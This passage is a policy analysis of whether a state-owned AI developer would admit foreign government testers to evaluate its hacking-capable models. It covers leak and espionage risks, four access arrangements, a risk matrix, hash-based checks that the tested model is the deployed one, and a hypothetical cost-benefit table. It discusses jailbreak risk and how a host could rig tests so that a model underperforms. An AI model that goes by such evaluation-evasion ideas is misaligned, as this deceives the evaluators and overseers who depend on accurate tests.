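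The host's armed forces might already be using the model. RUSI mentions claims that AI models supported the American operation to extract Nicolás Maduro from Venezuela. The Cairo Review cites reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A foreign tester who found how to jailbreak or hijack such a model would know how to disrupt a military operation.

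The host could reduce this risk by giving testers the model without the system the army had built around it. They would then see no targets, military data or links to weapons. But a jailbreak that works on the model alone may well work on the military system too. The host would have to weigh the risk of an ally finding such a weakness against the risk of leaving it for an enemy to find.

Fear of leaks is probably the most common reason given for secrecy. Aschenbrenner thinks private developers' security is so poor that they might as well hand their work to the Chinese Communist Party. He wants extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Anyone who believes this is unlikely to want another government's testers inside an AI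 developer, even if that government is friendly.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats it as less certain that a central project would be safer. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks.) A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But it would also attract more determined spies, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones. By comparison, a dozen supervised visitors without a copy of the weights would add little risk. A security officer could still object that the visitors, unlike the researchers, are not essential to the project.

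A nationalized developer might also want to keep the software flaws its model finds secret, so its government's spies can use them. Foreign testers who watch the model find a flaw would learn about it too. Their government would probably want it fixed, and the host government would then lose a way into foreign computers. A private developer has much less reason to object, since it does not spy on foreign networks and can improve its reputation by reporting flaws.

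There is little public evidence of how much governments value these flaws, beyond the reports about the NSA and Mythos. Their value probably falls quickly, because freely available models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. Testers can also avoid the problem by using flaws that are already public, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, or by using a practice network built for the purpose.

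The last reason for pessimism is that nationalization removes a private firm with its own motives to admit foreign testers. Forethought argues that a single Western project would have no Western competitor to outdo and much less need to sell its services. There would also be fewer outside experts able to recognise and expose malpractice. The project's founders could require it to be open about its abilities and risks, but a government could drop that rule more easily than a company could drop a practice its sales depended on.

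This argument may overstate how much a company's goodwill helps foreign evaluators. When the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold models back from British testers in September 2026, neither company seems to have resisted. Goodwill helps mainly when the home government does not care, and governments now care a good deal about models that are good at hacking.

### Reasons to say yes

Allies who cannot see what a state developer is building may decide to build their own AI. University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) summarises a paper by Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski, who expect unexplained limits on AI to cause costly duplication, even among allies, as happened with satellite navigation. The mere possibility that the United States would deny others its GPS signal led Europe to fund Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and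 China to build BeiDou.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) argues that a group of middle powers could feasibly build rival frontier models together, and must do so to protect their sovereignty. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) instead suggests an American-led partnership with allies. Allies that had helped pay for a model would have a strong claim to test it.

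Testing would address only part of the allies' concern. An ally that could test a powerful model but not use it might learn only how far behind it was. Europe built Galileo because it feared losing access to GPS, and permission to inspect the American satellites would not have removed that fear.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other and stop relying on commercial contracts. They are mainly concerned with countries that use foreign AI to defend critical infrastructure, but the idea also suits testing. If the state owned the developer, only the state could give a guarantee. A guarantee useful to an evaluator would have to specify which models it covered, how early and how deep the access would be, and how much warning the host must give before suspending access. A promise by one president would not be enough, as Britain discovered after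 1945.

A host might also want the foreign testers' expertise. Rosen and Covino call the UK institute a "resource multiplier" for its American counterpart, and recommend joint evaluations and staff exchanges. They also want Congress to give the American institute at least $84 million a year, about eight times what it was due to receive in 2026, which would make it less reliant on the British.

But more money would not give the host an independent opinion. Everyone on a state project would answer to the same leaders and work to the same deadlines, and an official who reported that the flagship model was dangerous might damage their career. A foreign tester would risk less by reporting this. This argument seems more likely to persuade the project's engineers than its security officials.

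The host could also ask to test the ally's models in return. Britain has little to offer, since Google DeepMind is American-owned. The United States and China each have models that the other would like to test, but the Americans can already download many of the best Chinese ones. If China's proposed export controls ended those downloads, American officials would have more reason to trade access.

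The most ambitious argument for foreign testing is that it could reassure a rival that might otherwise race ahead or attack first. The Cairo Review's main concern about soft nationalization is that Washington and Beijing will each take the other's controls as evidence of a weapons programme. Forethought thinks a central Western project would probably make China speed up its own work and try harder to steal the model weights. It also mentions that China might blockade Taiwan to slow the Americans down. Aschenbrenner wants American data centres protected against sabotage or attack.

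Sarah Kreps, in Perry World House's collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), attributes much of the danger to a long period in which the state of the technology is unclear and governments may miscalculate. Testing by a rival's experts could reduce that uncertainty.

But the results could alarm the rival instead of reassuring it. If Chinese testers found that an American model was far better than theirs at breaking into networks, Beijing would have good reason to hurry, and in a crisis it might be tempted to act before the Americans could use the model widely. Kreps does not rely on inspection, and argues that developing AGI faster could make the world more stable. Miles Brundage warns in the same collection that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners, which could cause an accident or a war.

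The Cairo Review recommends that the United States and China discuss how to evaluate dangerous abilities, warn each other before releasing high-risk models and report incidents. They could do all of this without letting a Chinese official use an American model.

### What rivals could work on together

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines which kinds of safety research are least risky for countries such as the United States and China to share. It considers whether joint work might advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the rival more than the host, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

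They judged shared protocols and verification research to be the easiest areas. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights, mostly consist of what both sides already know, and neither side needs access to the other's models. Verification research looks for ways to check claims about AI systems. Verification can confirm something a country has already declared without revealing much else, although inspectors in a data centre might notice details of its hardware and security.

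Bucknall and colleagues consider evaluations harder to share. A good evaluator knows how to get the best performance out of a model, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. A cyber test may reveal what the tester knows about real networks. Joint exercises can also give visitors privileged access to the model, which they could abuse. The researchers do not rule out working together on evaluations, but suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased statements.

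These are reasoned judgements about risk, and the paper does not weigh them against the benefits. Still, they suggest that a rival's request to test a state-built hacking model would be one of the hardest to grant. In the early 1960s, the United States did give the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations, but those designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. It is harder to measure how well a model hacks without revealing what the government wants to keep secret.

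### Ways to limit what testers see

A government does not have to choose between full access and none. It could use one of four arrangements, or move from one to another as trust grew:

1. **Supervised testing on the host's premises.** Foreign testers question the model on the host's computers while its staff watch, and they take nothing away without permission.
2. **Joint teams.** Foreign and local testers work together, possibly with access to the model's internal workings.
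3. **Agreed tests run by the host.** The foreign institute supplies the tasks, and the host runs them and returns the model's answers.
4. **Results only.** The host runs the tasks but returns only a score, or whether the model passed an agreed threshold.

The Open Skies Treaty uses a similar compromise for military observation flights. According to Bucknall and colleagues, the visiting country may carry only certified sensors with a set resolution. The host can inspect the aircraft beforehand or supply one of its own.

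*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a RUSI report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), offers a way to compare what these arrangements expose. Its Access–Risk Matrix, developed in three workshops, rates different kinds of access against risks such as theft and tampering. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that the access makes the harm noticeably easier.

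The matrix does not rate the four arrangements directly. The table below pairs each with the kind of access it most resembles.

| Arrangement | Closest access in the matrix | High risks | Medium risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing | Questioning the model | Jailbreaks | Copying the model from its answers; misuse; stolen logins; access that continues too long |
| Joint team that reads internals | Reading weights and internal states | Theft of the weights; accidental exposure | Working out how the model was built; jailbreaks; misuse; stolen logins |
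| Joint team that alters the model | Changing weights or safety controls | Tampering; jailbreaks; misuse; access that continues too long | Theft; accidental exposure; stolen logins |
| Host-run tests, or results only | Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Working out the model's abilities and direction; jailbreaks; stolen logins |

The ratings make joint teams look much more dangerous than the other options, particularly if visitors can alter the model. They also show that test results are themselves sensitive. A government that returns only a score avoids the risk of visitors using the model's answers to copy it, but still reveals something about what the model can do. The rating for host-run tests is probably too severe for a simple pass or fail, because the matrix applies it to everything from a summary to a list of known weaknesses.

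Hurel and colleagues considered only private evaluators and independent researchers, and excluded government regulators. They describe the ratings as indicative, and Google supported the project. Foreign government evaluators would raise an additional problem. They would belong to the kind of organisation that the controls are meant to stop, because the study lists state-sponsored groups among the main threats in every category except accidents.

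Many of the report's safeguards would work for a state developer. The host could screen visitors, log their sessions, use a computing environment that blocks data exports, and set logins to expire. The contractual safeguards would be harder to apply, because the host could not easily sue another government. A treaty could replace the contract, but the main penalty for breaking it would be the loss of future access.

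Foreign testers would take risks too, because a host that logs their questions may learn what their country knows about real attacks. If the host runs the tests itself, it also sees them in advance unless the testers withhold them until just before the run. A host that wanted a low score could then prepare the model to fail.

### Proving that the tested model is the one in use

Foreign testers also need to know that the host has given them the right model. The host could give them an older or weaker version, or run the right model with hidden instructions to do badly. It could also let them test the right model and then train it further afterwards.

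A strong result is easier to trust than a weak one. If visiting testers watch a model break into a network it has never seen, they know the host has a model with that ability, but a failure does not rule out a more capable model elsewhere. Proof of the tested model's identity therefore matters most when the host wants to show that its model is not dangerous, which is also when a rival is most likely to be suspicious.

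One way to provide this proof would be to use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one number in the weights would almost certainly produce a completely different hash, and the hash by itself does not give away the weights. The check would have three steps:

1. Before the test, the host gives the visitors the hash of the model's weights.
2. The test computer calculates the hash of the weights it has loaded, and the visitors compare the two.
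3. Later, the visitors choose a computer on which the state is using the model and ask for the same check there.

The second step requires hardware that both sides trust to report accurately. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival that helps design this hardware could hide a backdoor in it, and suggest developing it openly and paying people to find flaws. The third step is harder, because the computers that matter most may be in an intelligence agency or a military headquarters. Each round of further training would also change the hash, so the host would have to declare every update.

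The matching hash would not verify the tools and instructions around the model, which can make it much better at hacking. Visitors would need to check these too, and many governments would refuse to show them.

If visitors could question the model in service, they could also compare its answers with those of the tested model. Suppose both give the same answer every time they receive the same question, and a substitute would differ on a share *d* of the questions. The chance that *k* randomly chosen questions all fail to reveal the switch is

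(1 − *d*)^*k*.

With *d* at 5% and 100 questions, that chance is about 0.6%. This would work well for a model that the state sold to the public, but not for a secret one, because foreign testers could not query it in use.

Bucknall and colleagues list "verifiable audits", whose reported results others can confirm, as a promising subject for cooperation between rivals. They think related methods for checking how countries use computing power are at an early stage. For now, an ally could probably accept some doubt about a model's identity because it has other information about the host, such as shared intelligence. A rival would have much less reason to believe the host's claims.

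### An ally asks to test a state-built hacking model

Suppose a government owns a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, and an ally asks to test it with the safeguards off. The government considers supervising the tests on its own premises or sharing only test results. The numbers in the table are hypothetical points, chosen to show how the decision works.

| Gain or loss to the host | Supervised testing | Results only |
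|---|---|---|
| Faults in the model that the ally helps to find | +30 | +15 |
| The ally's goodwill and cooperation | +30 | +15 |
| Expected cost of a serious leak | −10 | −1 |
| Secret software flaws that the ally learns and has fixed | −40 | 0 |
| Staff time and preparation | −5 | −5 |
| **Total** | **+5** | **+24** |

The leak figures assume that a serious leak would mean a loss of 1,000 points, and that the chance of one is 1% under supervised testing and 0.1% under results only. The fourth row assumes that the ally's testers see the model find four flaws worth 10 points each to the host's spies.

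On these numbers, the host gains from either arrangement but prefers results only. The preference depends mainly on the value of the secret flaws. If each is worth *v* points, supervised testing is worth

45 − 4*v*,

while results only is worth 24 whatever *v* is. The host should choose supervised testing if a flaw is worth less than 5.25 points. Above 11.25 points, supervised testing is worse than refusing the request altogether.

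Halving the value of each flaw to 5 therefore changes the answer, but doubling or halving any other row in both columns at once does not. For example, if the risk of a leak doubled, supervised testing would become a net loss, but the results-only option would still be the better choice by a wide margin.

Officials in the same government could disagree sharply about *v*. An agency that breaks into foreign networks would want to keep a useful flaw secret for as long as possible, while one that defends the country's hospitals would want it fixed immediately. The NSA does both jobs. If a Chinese model was likely to find the flaw within a few months, the flaw would be worth less for offense and more urgent to fix, which could push *v* below 5.25 or even below zero.

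The host could also change the test. If the ally agreed to use a practice network running software written for the test, the testers would learn no flaws in real products. The value in the fourth row would fall to zero and supervised testing would be worth 45 points, which makes it easily the better option. The ally would learn less about what the model could do to its own hospitals and power stations, but much more than it would from a single score.

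Either arrangement could still fail if the host wanted to hide how capable the model was or that it existed. If the host would lose more than 24 extra points from the ally knowing this, even results-only access would not be worthwhile.

The host government would also weigh the risk differently for a rival. Anything the rival's testers learned would reach their government immediately, so the host could not treat that as a 1% risk. It might still offer a pass-or-fail result if it badly wanted to show that the model was below some agreed limit, but the rival would want proof that it had tested the right model.
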